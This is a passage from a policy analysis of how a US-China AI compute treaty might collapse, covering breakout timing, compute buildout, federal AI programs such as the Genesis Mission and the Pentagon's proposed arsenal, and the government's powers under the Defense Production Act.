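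The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought applies this estimate twice for 2033 and four times for 2040, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Companies would have had to publish every training method that the governments had judged too dangerous, so a country that broke the deal could also begin using those methods. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion.

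These speeds depend on how much extra compute accelerates research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. A 100-fold increase would then make research ten times faster and a 10,000-fold increase would make it 100 times faster, so the year would shrink to between three and four days in 2040. Even that may be too fast, since some training steps have to happen in sequence however many chips are available. But a government that expected to have months to react would still have far less time.

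How bad this would be depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought argues that if an uncontrolled explosion is almost certain to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

### Destroying the new compute

Plan A anticipates this problem, so it proposes that each country build its new data centers within its rival's reach. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains the choice of Mongolia for the American ones. The United States could not defend them there against China, but it could wreck them as it left, so China would gain nothing by seizing them. If the data centers were farther from China, the two sides might fight over them, the United States might keep them, or China might decide they were not worth attacking.

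After the destruction, each country would fall back on a reserve called cold storage, about as large as the stock of compute it had before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80% of the reserve compute and China 8%, compared with 35% and 20% of the compute in the data centers operating in 2040. So a breakdown that went as planned would leave American developers with far less compute than before, but would restore their ten-to-one advantage over China.

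Forethought thinks the plan could fail in several ways. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the cheating country might already have finished its intelligence explosion. That country might also have secretly disabled the shutdown controls on its chips, or be ready to fly in troops to defend the buildings.

Retaliation would also deprive the other government of far more than its own data centers. A country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon replace the chips, so the factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips. A proposal to destroy most of the economy would meet much fiercer resistance. Few governments would be reassured by Forethought's suggested remedy, which is to let highly reliable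 AI systems, instead of people, decide to bomb the data centers when they detect a violation.

The critic in *AI 2040* adds that leaders would not have a clear warning signal. Radar can show that missiles are coming, but a president would have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether a training run is dangerous. A government might also use the mechanism for another purpose. China, for example, might gain by wrecking everyone's compute if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Kokotajlo had already answered the critic's complaint that the plan lacks procedures for settling disputes. He argued that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation and invited proposals for a better one, but his reply does not solve the problem of the warning signal.

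If the destruction failed, the United States would have 35% of a world total 10,000 times larger, or over 4,000 times the compute it had in 2030. If the destruction worked, the country would have roughly what it had in 2030. Nobody could tell investors in advance how much compute companies would have for a breakout, because that would depend on what two governments did in a few days.

Another option is to prevent the buildup of compute in the first place. Forethought leans toward banning new compute and chip factories at first and letting software improve slowly. It argues that governments could easily allow more data centers later, but would struggle to remove them once they were built. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the team behind the plan, also considers limiting capabilities mainly through compute and says this would be easier to enforce. A contributor to the scenario estimates,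 in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

If governments adopted such a version, companies would not keep spending as assumed, because the treaty would be designed to prevent it. They would have the chips they owned at signing, minus those that had worn out, plus any replacements the treaty allowed. Some would have put their money into other businesses. A federal program would face much weaker private competition when the limits ended, although it too would have to rebuild the supply chain.

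### Gan's model of catch-up time

In Gan's example, a two-year pause roughly halves the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader. This result depends on how the follower makes progress, which it does through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up ideas from the leader. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

Suppose the leader stops. The follower learns quickly at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap closes, and eventually it must rely on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

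T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A higher a makes T smaller. In the full model a keeps rising, because research also speeds up as models improve and chips accumulate.

If both countries pause but keep buying chips, the gap between them stays the same while their capacity to do research doubles every year. A follower that cheats after one year of the pause needs 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years it needs only 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. There would be even less time to react if the countries were more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months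 even at the start of the pause. Plan A would bring China closer to that position.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and his growth rate is too high for Plan A's pause. He assumes compute doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years. At the plan's middle rate for 2034 to 2040, it would grow only about 2.5-fold in that time. Catch-up time would still fall during the pause, but more slowly than in Gan's example.

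Being overtaken may not be decisive either. In one run of the model, the follower cheats from the start and passes the leader while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The leader restarts after the pause and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something important before then.

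An American breakout would be an advance by the leader. Gan assumes a fixed window for that case, but notes that if it also shrank as compute grew, it could become the tighter limit and cooperation would fail sooner. Under his equation for the leader's progress, a leader at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it paused at the start of that period and kept adding chips at his assumed rate, which would break no rule, it would need about 11 months after a one-year pause and about six and a half after a two-year pause.

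### The first weeks, with chips already in place

How fast could the companies pass the old limits? A simple calculation gives a lower bound. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its maximum rate, and a large training run might use 40% of that. A million H100-equivalents would then deliver

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second,

or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly 4% of what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, so a company could plausibly have this many available. The table also shows ten million.

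| Size of training run, in FLOP | Time on 1 million H100-equivalents | Time on 10 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³, the draft's cap on further training of old models | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10²⁴, the draft's cap on new training runs | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 4 × 10²⁴, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the cap | 14.5 days | 1.4 days |
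| 10²⁸, or 10,000 times the cap | 289 days | 29 days |

A million chips would pass the cap in less than an hour and reach 500 times the cap in about two weeks. At the same utilization, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would need about five years to reach the cap. The companies' advantage in a breakout would come from owning very large clusters when the limits ended.

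The companies would have to take those chips off other work. Under any of the three designs, most of the hardware would be serving customers when the limits lapsed, and companies with negative free cash flow need that income. If a company kept 80% of a million H100-equivalents on customer work, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten weeks, instead of two with all the chips. The company could finish faster by breaking contracts or renting capacity from others. A government that wanted the run finished sooner might have to pay for the lost business or order companies to accept the loss.

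The calculation also omits the work before and after a large run. Developers usually test their methods on many smaller models first, which takes chips and time. After years under a cap, nobody would have recent experience of training at 500 times the capped scale. The first attempts might fail because of faulty equipment, unstable software or bad choices of data. Connecting a million chips well enough to reach 40% utilization would also be hard, especially in buildings designed for inference. After the run, engineers would still need weeks or months to train the model for particular tasks and test it.

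Skilled researchers could be as scarce as chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Their treaty would forbid much of what these people do, and after ten years many would have changed careers. Even a company that had kept its data centers would then have to rebuild its research teams. Under Plan A or a cap only on training, the teams would have kept working.

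Better algorithms could make the companies faster than the table suggests. If methods had kept improving at their recent rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years would match one of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP using methods from when the treaty was signed. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A ban on research, if it worked, would deny companies most of this advantage.

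A company with a million usable chips, an experienced team and tested methods could probably train far beyond the cap within a few months. One that had spent a decade running old models would take longer, perhaps a year or more, even with the same hardware. Neither company's progress in the early months would depend much on new spending.

### The following years, with new chips and data centers

New construction would matter once companies wanted more computing power than their existing chips could deliver. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take more than nine months on a million H100-equivalents, so waiting for additional chips might be quicker. The companies would then need chip factories, buildings, electricity and workers.

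A single site can be built quickly. CFG's *Special Compute Zones FAQ*, a European think tank's proposal for faster construction, says xAI's Colossus reportedly took about four months to begin operating. That matches the record in Epoch AI's data. The fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months, and an ordinary project would take longer. In Europe, CFG reports, permits alone often take more than 48 months. A known expiry date would let American companies do some of this work before the limits lapsed.

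Building many sites at once takes longer than the record for building one suggests. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to expand and being able to use the new compute. When Epoch made the estimate, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. A simple projection had it reaching $1 trillion worth around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. The delay applies to a developer's total compute, so its largest training run could still grow faster for a while if the developer gave that run a larger share of its chips.

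Companies could also run short of workers. More than 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. At that ratio, the 10 gigawatts that SpaceX wants to add in 2027 would need about 42,000 people, and 100 gigawatts would need about 417,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so higher pay could attract enough of them for a few years. Those wages would rise sharply in a breakout if every large company built at once.

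A treaty would shape this period as much as the first few weeks. If compute had kept growing under the treaty, chip factories would be running at full capacity and construction crews would be experienced, but companies would find it hard to go much faster. Epoch AI argues that in 2026, with AI investment already close to $1 trillion a year, speeding up the whole buildout would require dramatic changes in the economy. If the treaty had stopped new data centers and factories, companies would have plenty of room to accelerate but a much smaller industry to supply them. They would have to order equipment from suppliers that had cut production or left the business and would want firm commitments before expanding again.

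## Could a federal program outgrow the companies?

In late 2026 the federal government's own AI projects are tiny compared with the companies'. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for 2027 to support AI supercomputers at the national laboratories, and both chambers refused. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much about every 14 hours. But Congress can spend far more in an emergency than in an ordinary year, and the United States has twice put a noticeable share of its economy into one technical project. A fair comparison has to include what Washington might spend after a treaty lapsed as well as what it spends now.

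### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

President Trump created the main civilian program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It combines AI, supercomputers and quantum computing for scientists at universities, companies and the department's 17 national laboratories. Darío Gil, who directs the program, says Americans spend $1 trillion a year on research and development, and he wants to double the productivity of that spending within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

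The government does not need to train a frontier model to reach that goal. The Energy Department demonstrated the Genesis Mission's software platform in July, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway that lets researchers choose among advanced AI models without waiting for procurement. So far the program looks more like a large customer of the AI companies than a competitor.

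Congress has paid for this work mostly through ordinary research budgets. The Department of Energy's scientific computing program received $1.12 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The department has also awarded $250 million to 278 research teams, mostly small ones. In October it awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects on subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy and rare-earth elements, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

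The $1.2 billion request was for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support several AI supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Little of it would have been new money for science. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) shows that the administration planned to take the $1.2 billion from unspent infrastructure funds while cutting the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion. Together, the two offices would have received only about $89 million more than the Office of Science had in 2026.

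House appropriators restored the Office of Science's budget and gave the AI office no money. In November, Senate appropriators proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The two chambers have not yet agreed, so the department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

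Supporters of the mission often cite two larger sums, both of which are pledges. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. That includes over $200 million for 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for 2027 from the Pentagon, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), but Congress has not yet passed the 2027 budget. The National Science Foundation promised at least $400 million for test beds and $100 million for preparing data. Yet Liu (2026) points out in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the administration wants to cut the foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, more than twice the annual budget for scientific computing.

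In November 2025 the Energy Department managed the three fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list, which ranks computers on a standard scientific calculation: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. But many of the companies' AI clusters are not on the list, so it is a poor measure of who is ahead in AI. Gil himself has spoken about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing.

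Companies are helping to fill that gap and paying for part of it. In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at Argonne, and that AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build two machines at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge deal combined public and private money, with the department hosting the machines and sharing their computing power with the companies. A laboratory would struggle to buy anything on this scale from its own budget. At 2025 prices, $1.2 billion would buy about 38,000 H100s, not including a building to house them. Solstice would have half as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, though they would be newer and faster.

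### The Pentagon's AI arsenal

The Pentagon has asked for much more. Its 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for connecting the services' command systems, including $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal," according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. The government would own this infrastructure. DefenseScoop reports a plan to spend $29.5 billion on supercomputers and highly secure data centers. Another budget document lists $4.2 billion for Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, a previously unfunded program, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. These figures probably overlap, so their sum would overstate the plan.

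If Congress approved the $46 billion, the government would gain AI data centers on a commercial scale. At Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt, the money would pay for roughly 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts, less than SpaceX alone already has.

Congress is unlikely to approve the $46 billion in its present form. The Pentagon put it in a separate $350 billion package, which the Department of War's (the administration's name for the Defense Department) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes as an integral part of its $1.45 trillion total. The package depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Republicans used reconciliation to add about $150 billion for defense in the 2026 budget, but Novelly's *'A terrible risk'* (2026) reported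 that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June about using it again.

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's package into the regular defense bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defense, drones and munitions among the committee's priorities, but not AI data centers. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense subcommittee, thinks Congress has run out of time for reconciliation this year, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill alone. Before the election, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would keep asking for the money whatever the result.

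The Pentagon also requested nearly $55 billion for a group that develops and buys autonomous weapons, up from $225 million, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. Some accounts of military AI spending include this money, but it would mostly pay for drones and other weapons and do little to help the government train a frontier model.

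### Epoch AI's estimate of an AI Manhattan Project

Current budgets show what Congress will pay for when it sees no emergency. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI, uses the two largest precedents to estimate what a national effort could do. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% during the Apollo program, equal to about $244 billion. The analysis assumes that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI chips and has all the political support it needs. Berg and Ho do not predict or recommend such a project.

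Their first calculation starts with money. Suppose a program spends $244 billion a year for three years and 80% of that goes on hardware. A dollar spent on H100s buys a capacity of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and Berg and Ho expect a dollar to buy 30% more each year. The program would then own

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.

They assume that the chips train one model for 100 days at 40% of their maximum rate. They also double the total because the chips can work twice as fast with a less precise number format. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

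The second calculation starts with chips. Using Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI compute, Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion. If sales kept following their trend, Americans would buy about $230 billion more each year. Together this would come to 27 million H100-equivalents, and Berg and Ho put a 100-day run on all of them at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. (With the utilization and number format from their first calculation, it would be about 1.9 × 10²⁹.)

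Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. A training run of that size would be about 500 times larger than the largest known run in mid-2025 and 10,000 times larger than the run for OpenAI's GPT-4. It would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

The two calculations agree fairly well because, by July 2025, the trend in private purchases was already close to an Apollo-sized budget. Most of the two-year gain therefore came from using all the chips for one model. The government would not have had to buy many more chips than companies were going to buy anyway.

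### Would there be enough power?

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Gas plants totaling 8.8 gigawatts were due to open in the United States in 2027, so a program could use most of that capacity and pay extra to have them finished sooner. It could also expand sites already under construction, such as the one in Abilene, Texas, and take electricity from nearby power stations. Berg and Ho conclude that chips would run short before power did.

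The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. If the cluster contained actual H100s, it would need about 38 gigawatts, based on the server figures that Berg and Ho use. Newer chips use less energy for the same work, but the 40% yearly improvement that Berg and Ho assume would not explain the whole gap. They also list 40% utilization among their power assumptions and seem to have multiplied the power needed by 40%. But a chip running at 40% of its maximum rate during training can still draw most of its full power. Without that reduction, the cluster would need about 18.5 gigawatts.

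The estimate based on construction costs is also higher. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that three years of spending at the Apollo level would pay for 15 to 24 gigawatts. A program that needed this much power could not rely on the new gas plants alone. It would have to take power from other users on a large scale, or spread the training run across many sites.

Berg and Ho mention other problems that could slow the project. A national effort might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could no longer get all the chips it needed. The smaller test runs that come before a large one would also take time, whatever the budget. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

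### How far the companies have moved past the benchmarks

The imagined Apollo-scale program would have spent $732 billion over three years. The four big companies now expect to spend about that much in 2026 alone. That is about three times the annual Apollo benchmark and six times the Manhattan Project's, though some of the money goes abroad and some has little to do with AI.

The table compares these efforts with American GDP, taken as about $31 trillion for the 2026 figures.

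| Effort | Billions of dollars a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's AI office, as requested | 1.2 | 0.004% |
| Pentagon's AI arsenal, if spent in a single year | 46 | 0.15% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 122 | 0.4% |
| Amazon's 2026 guidance | 220 | 0.7% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 244 | 0.8% |
| AI investment in the United States, early 2026 | about 430 | 1.4% |
| Four companies' 2026 guidance | 720–740 | about 2.4% |

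Epoch AI's estimate of AI investment in the United States is the fairest of these figures to compare with a federal program, and it is 75% higher than NASA's peak share. To match that investment, Congress would have to provide almost 40% of the $1.1 trillion the Pentagon requested through the regular budget for 2027.

An Apollo-scale program would be slightly larger than Amazon's current budget and about a third the size of all four companies' budgets combined. It could outspend any single company on AI, but the companies' total would have to fall by two-thirds before the program outspent all four combined. A recession alone would be unlikely to cut their spending that much, but years under a treaty that discouraged new data centers might. The same program would then be the country's largest buyer of AI chips.

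However, federal money might not add much computing power at first. If chip factories were already at full capacity, the government would bid against Amazon and Google for the same chips, which would raise prices and move chips from one owner to another. Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out this effect on prices.

### Pooling the chips

Even without building anything, a federal program could put chips from several companies to work on one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and that this would bring progress forward by about a year. (The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year.)

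Epoch AI's later data on chip owners suggest a similar or slightly smaller gain. If the five largest American owners pooled all their chips, they would have about 2.8 times as much computing power as Google alone, equal to about nine months of growth at the fourfold rate. But Google rents many of its chips to other developers, so the gain would be larger compared with what Google can use for its own models.

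Pooling the chips would be harder than the arithmetic suggests because they are in hundreds of buildings, come in several incompatible designs and already have customers. The companies also disagree about how to build advanced AI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay from November 2024, asks who would choose among their approaches and whether the leading companies would have to merge. If officials chose the wrong approach, the whole country would lose time, whereas if one of several competing companies did, the others could still get ahead.

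The treaty's terms would affect how useful pooling chips was. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, officials could use the treaty's register to find chips for a national project, at least if the country broke the exit terms and kept the chips. Under Finke's cap, which covers only training, the companies would have spread their chips across data centers that served customers, so it would take longer to gather enough of them for one training run.

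A program could also offer priority with suppliers. A company cannot always buy what it needs on time, as Microsoft found when its suppliers delivered late. The government could use the Defense Production Act to move a project's orders for transformers, turbines and chips ahead of other customers' orders. It could do the same for a company's project, so the companies might get this benefit without a federal program.

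### Would the government take charge anyway?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government AI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to become so important to military power that officials would not leave it to private companies. He also expected China to try to steal the models and the methods behind them, and he thought only the government could protect them against a determined foreign intelligence service. The hardware would be another pressure, since he projected that a single cluster could cost as much as a trillion dollars. He did not think the government would have to nationalize the companies, which might instead work under federal direction as defense contractors do.

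A few months later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, went further and asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The Commission defined this as AI that equals or surpasses people at every mental task. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which gives orders for them priority over other orders.

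Hyperdimensional's essay criticizes the commission for making this its first recommendation without justifying it anywhere in a report of almost 800 pages. The essay compares AI to electricity and computers, which made modern weapons possible but spread through the whole economy. Neither came out of a single secret project to make a particular device. The writer also doubted that larger models would justify data centers costing $100 billion, or that the government would add much if the models did not justify them.

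Companies have since spent far more than that on data centers, so investors evidently disagreed with the writer about whether such facilities were worth building. The spending also weakened part of the commission's case, because Congress has less reason to pay for hardware that the private sector will buy voluntarily. Two years after the recommendation, Congress has not funded anything like the commission's program. The Energy Department has repeatedly compared its AI work to the Manhattan Project, but the Genesis Mission's goals and budget are quite different.

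Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true, and some of it already looks right. He correctly predicted that the hardware would become very expensive, though companies have been able to pay for it so far. The administration has also shown more interest in AI for national security. In June 2026 it issued an executive order and a security memorandum, three days apart, telling agencies to adopt AI much faster. The request for a sovereign AI arsenal is the closest the government has come to planning large clusters of its own, but it is for military computing, and Congress has not funded it.

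His argument makes two predictions, and they need not both come true. The first, that officials will become closely involved in advanced AI, seems very likely if AI matters as much to national security as he thinks. The second is that they will do so through a central project like the Manhattan Project. Officials could get much of what they want in other ways, for instance by helping a company protect its models in return for a say in important decisions. ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, began with Pentagon money and universities did most of the work, but it never resembled the Manhattan Project in cost or secrecy.

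The government could also act too late. If a company trained a system that could do AI research on its own, using hardware that many other companies also had, several of those companies might be close behind by the time officials understood what had happened. Seizing one project would then not give the government control. Officials would have a better chance if earlier systems had alarmed them and the next advance needed hardware that nobody yet owned, because they would have years to take control of the supply.

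A treaty would make the second situation more likely. After years of counting chips and inspecting training runs, both governments would understand what the systems could do and have the staff and records to act quickly. A collapse in relations with China would give a president a reason to use that staff and those records. Congress's reluctance in 2026 is therefore good evidence about ordinary years, but much weaker evidence about the year a treaty ended. The president could rely on the companies if they were rich and had large clusters, but might have to start a federal program to get a breakout at all if they had stopped building.

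### How quickly could a program begin?

A federal program can spend money only after Congress provides it, and Congress is often late. The fiscal year starts on October 1, but the Senate did not pass the Energy Department's regular funding for 2026 until January 15, according to Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills for 2027 when that fiscal year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Stopgap laws fund agencies at roughly the previous year's level but generally do not let them start new programs.

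The Genesis Mission shows how long federal funding takes even when both parties support the idea. Trump signed the order in November 2025, and the White House asked for the supercomputer money in April 2026. House appropriators finished their bill in late May, and senators released theirs in November. A year after the order, the mission still had no 2027 budget, while xAI had built the first part of Colossus in four months.

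Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, said in April that the Genesis Mission needed "a lot more" money but that the exact amount was hard to define, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Companies are also unsure how much they need to spend on AI. But Amazon raised its 2026 budget by $20 billion between January and October without asking anyone's permission, while the department would have to persuade both chambers of Congress to approve an increase.

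Choosing who gets the money takes more time. The department opened its main competition for Genesis research in March 2026, received thousands of applications and announced the first winners in July. Most of the larger awards came in October. These awards were modest, and a contract for a data center costing tens of billions of dollars would attract more scrutiny. A losing bidder could also challenge the result.

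A program would also need people who know how to train very large models, and almost all of them work for companies. Most civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher can make. Contractors run all but one of the national laboratories, so the laboratories can offer more, but they would struggle to match the richest companies. Many researchers are not American citizens, and security clearances can take months. An emergency law could relax the rules on pay and clearances but could not produce more experienced researchers, so the government would probably hire the companies' teams through contracts.

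Emergency funding could avoid most of the delay in Congress. In March 2020, lawmakers passed more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. If the public saw the end of a treaty as a comparable emergency, Congress could fund an Apollo-scale program within weeks.

The war with Iran is a less encouraging example. American operations began on February 28, 2026, but the White House did not send Congress its $87.6 billion emergency request until June 24. Lackey (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the request had no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump had ordered agencies to adopt that month. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail. Lackey's company sells planning software to the military, so he has an interest, but the figures come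 from the request itself. The war had also drained the operating budgets that commands normally use to buy such software. If a treaty collapsed during a military crisis with China, an AI program would have to compete with ships, missiles and fuel for emergency money.

If a treaty was due to expire, or required a year's notice of withdrawal, Congress could prepare a budget before the limits ended. With the four months' notice that Finke proposes, the ordinary budget process would barely have started by then.

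Even with prompt funding, the government could not get new computing power quickly, because memory is in short supply and a very large data center takes a year or more to build. A program with $244 billion to spend and no clusters of its own could start sooner by renting chips from the companies and paying them to delay other customers' work. During that first year the government could decide what to train and pay for it, but the companies would still own the machines and employ most of the people who ran them.

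## What could the government legally order the companies to do?

If the government lacked large clusters of its own, it might try to order companies to rent it theirs. No federal statute expressly lets the president make an AI company start, speed up or stop a training run. Officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote for steel, fuel, electricity and exports. Most of these laws work well for redirecting existing goods to different customers but less well for getting new ones produced, and courts have rarely considered how they apply to software.

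### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Congress has always given the act an end date. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

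Since the 2025 lapse, Congress has extended the act only a few months at a time. The first extension ran to January 30, 2026, and the second to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The third runs to December 11, according to its text in the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed it on September 2 as part of the stopgap law that funds the government.

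Another short extension of the DPA seems likely. The White House budget office has begun preparing for a stopgap spending bill that would last until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and that bill could also extend the DPA. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the act until September 2031, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

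The law firm Haynes Boone explains that if the act lapsed, agencies could not sign new priority contracts, but could arguably still place priority orders under contracts they had already signed. A government that knew when a treaty would expire could therefore sign such contracts with cloud companies in advance. Four sections of the act have no end date, so they would stay in force. One protects companies from lawsuits when they obey an order, and another gives competitors a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under federal supervision. Companies that agreed to pool their chips for a national project would need that defense.

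### Priority orders and allocation

The act's strongest powers are in Title I, which lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and to fill it before its other contracts. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Companies call these contracts "rated orders" because each carries a rating that sets its priority. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before ordinary business.

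The Commerce Department's rules normally give a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though officials can shorten this to a few hours in some emergencies. If a company cannot fill an order on time, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the government will not meet its usual terms of sale. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for Amazon, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

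Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, forbid it to use facilities for a particular purpose, or set the maximum quantity of a service that anyone may devote to one use. A limit of this kind on AI chips would be a domestic compute cap. The government has seldom used allocation in recent decades, but it did so in April 2020 to keep masks and other protective equipment from leaving the country without federal approval.

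Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I generally, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. A single order for chip time would therefore be easier to justify than a nationwide plan for rationing chips.

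The bill that passed the House committee would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would probably not stop a president after the collapse of a treaty with China, which would be an obvious reason to declare an emergency.

### Funding and information demands

Under Title III, the president can support production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. Officials can also buy equipment and install it in private plants, so the government could own chips inside a company's data center. Funding can begin quickly because the president can waive several requirements in a national emergency or to prevent a serious shortage. Trump used this waiver power in October for oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*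 (2026).

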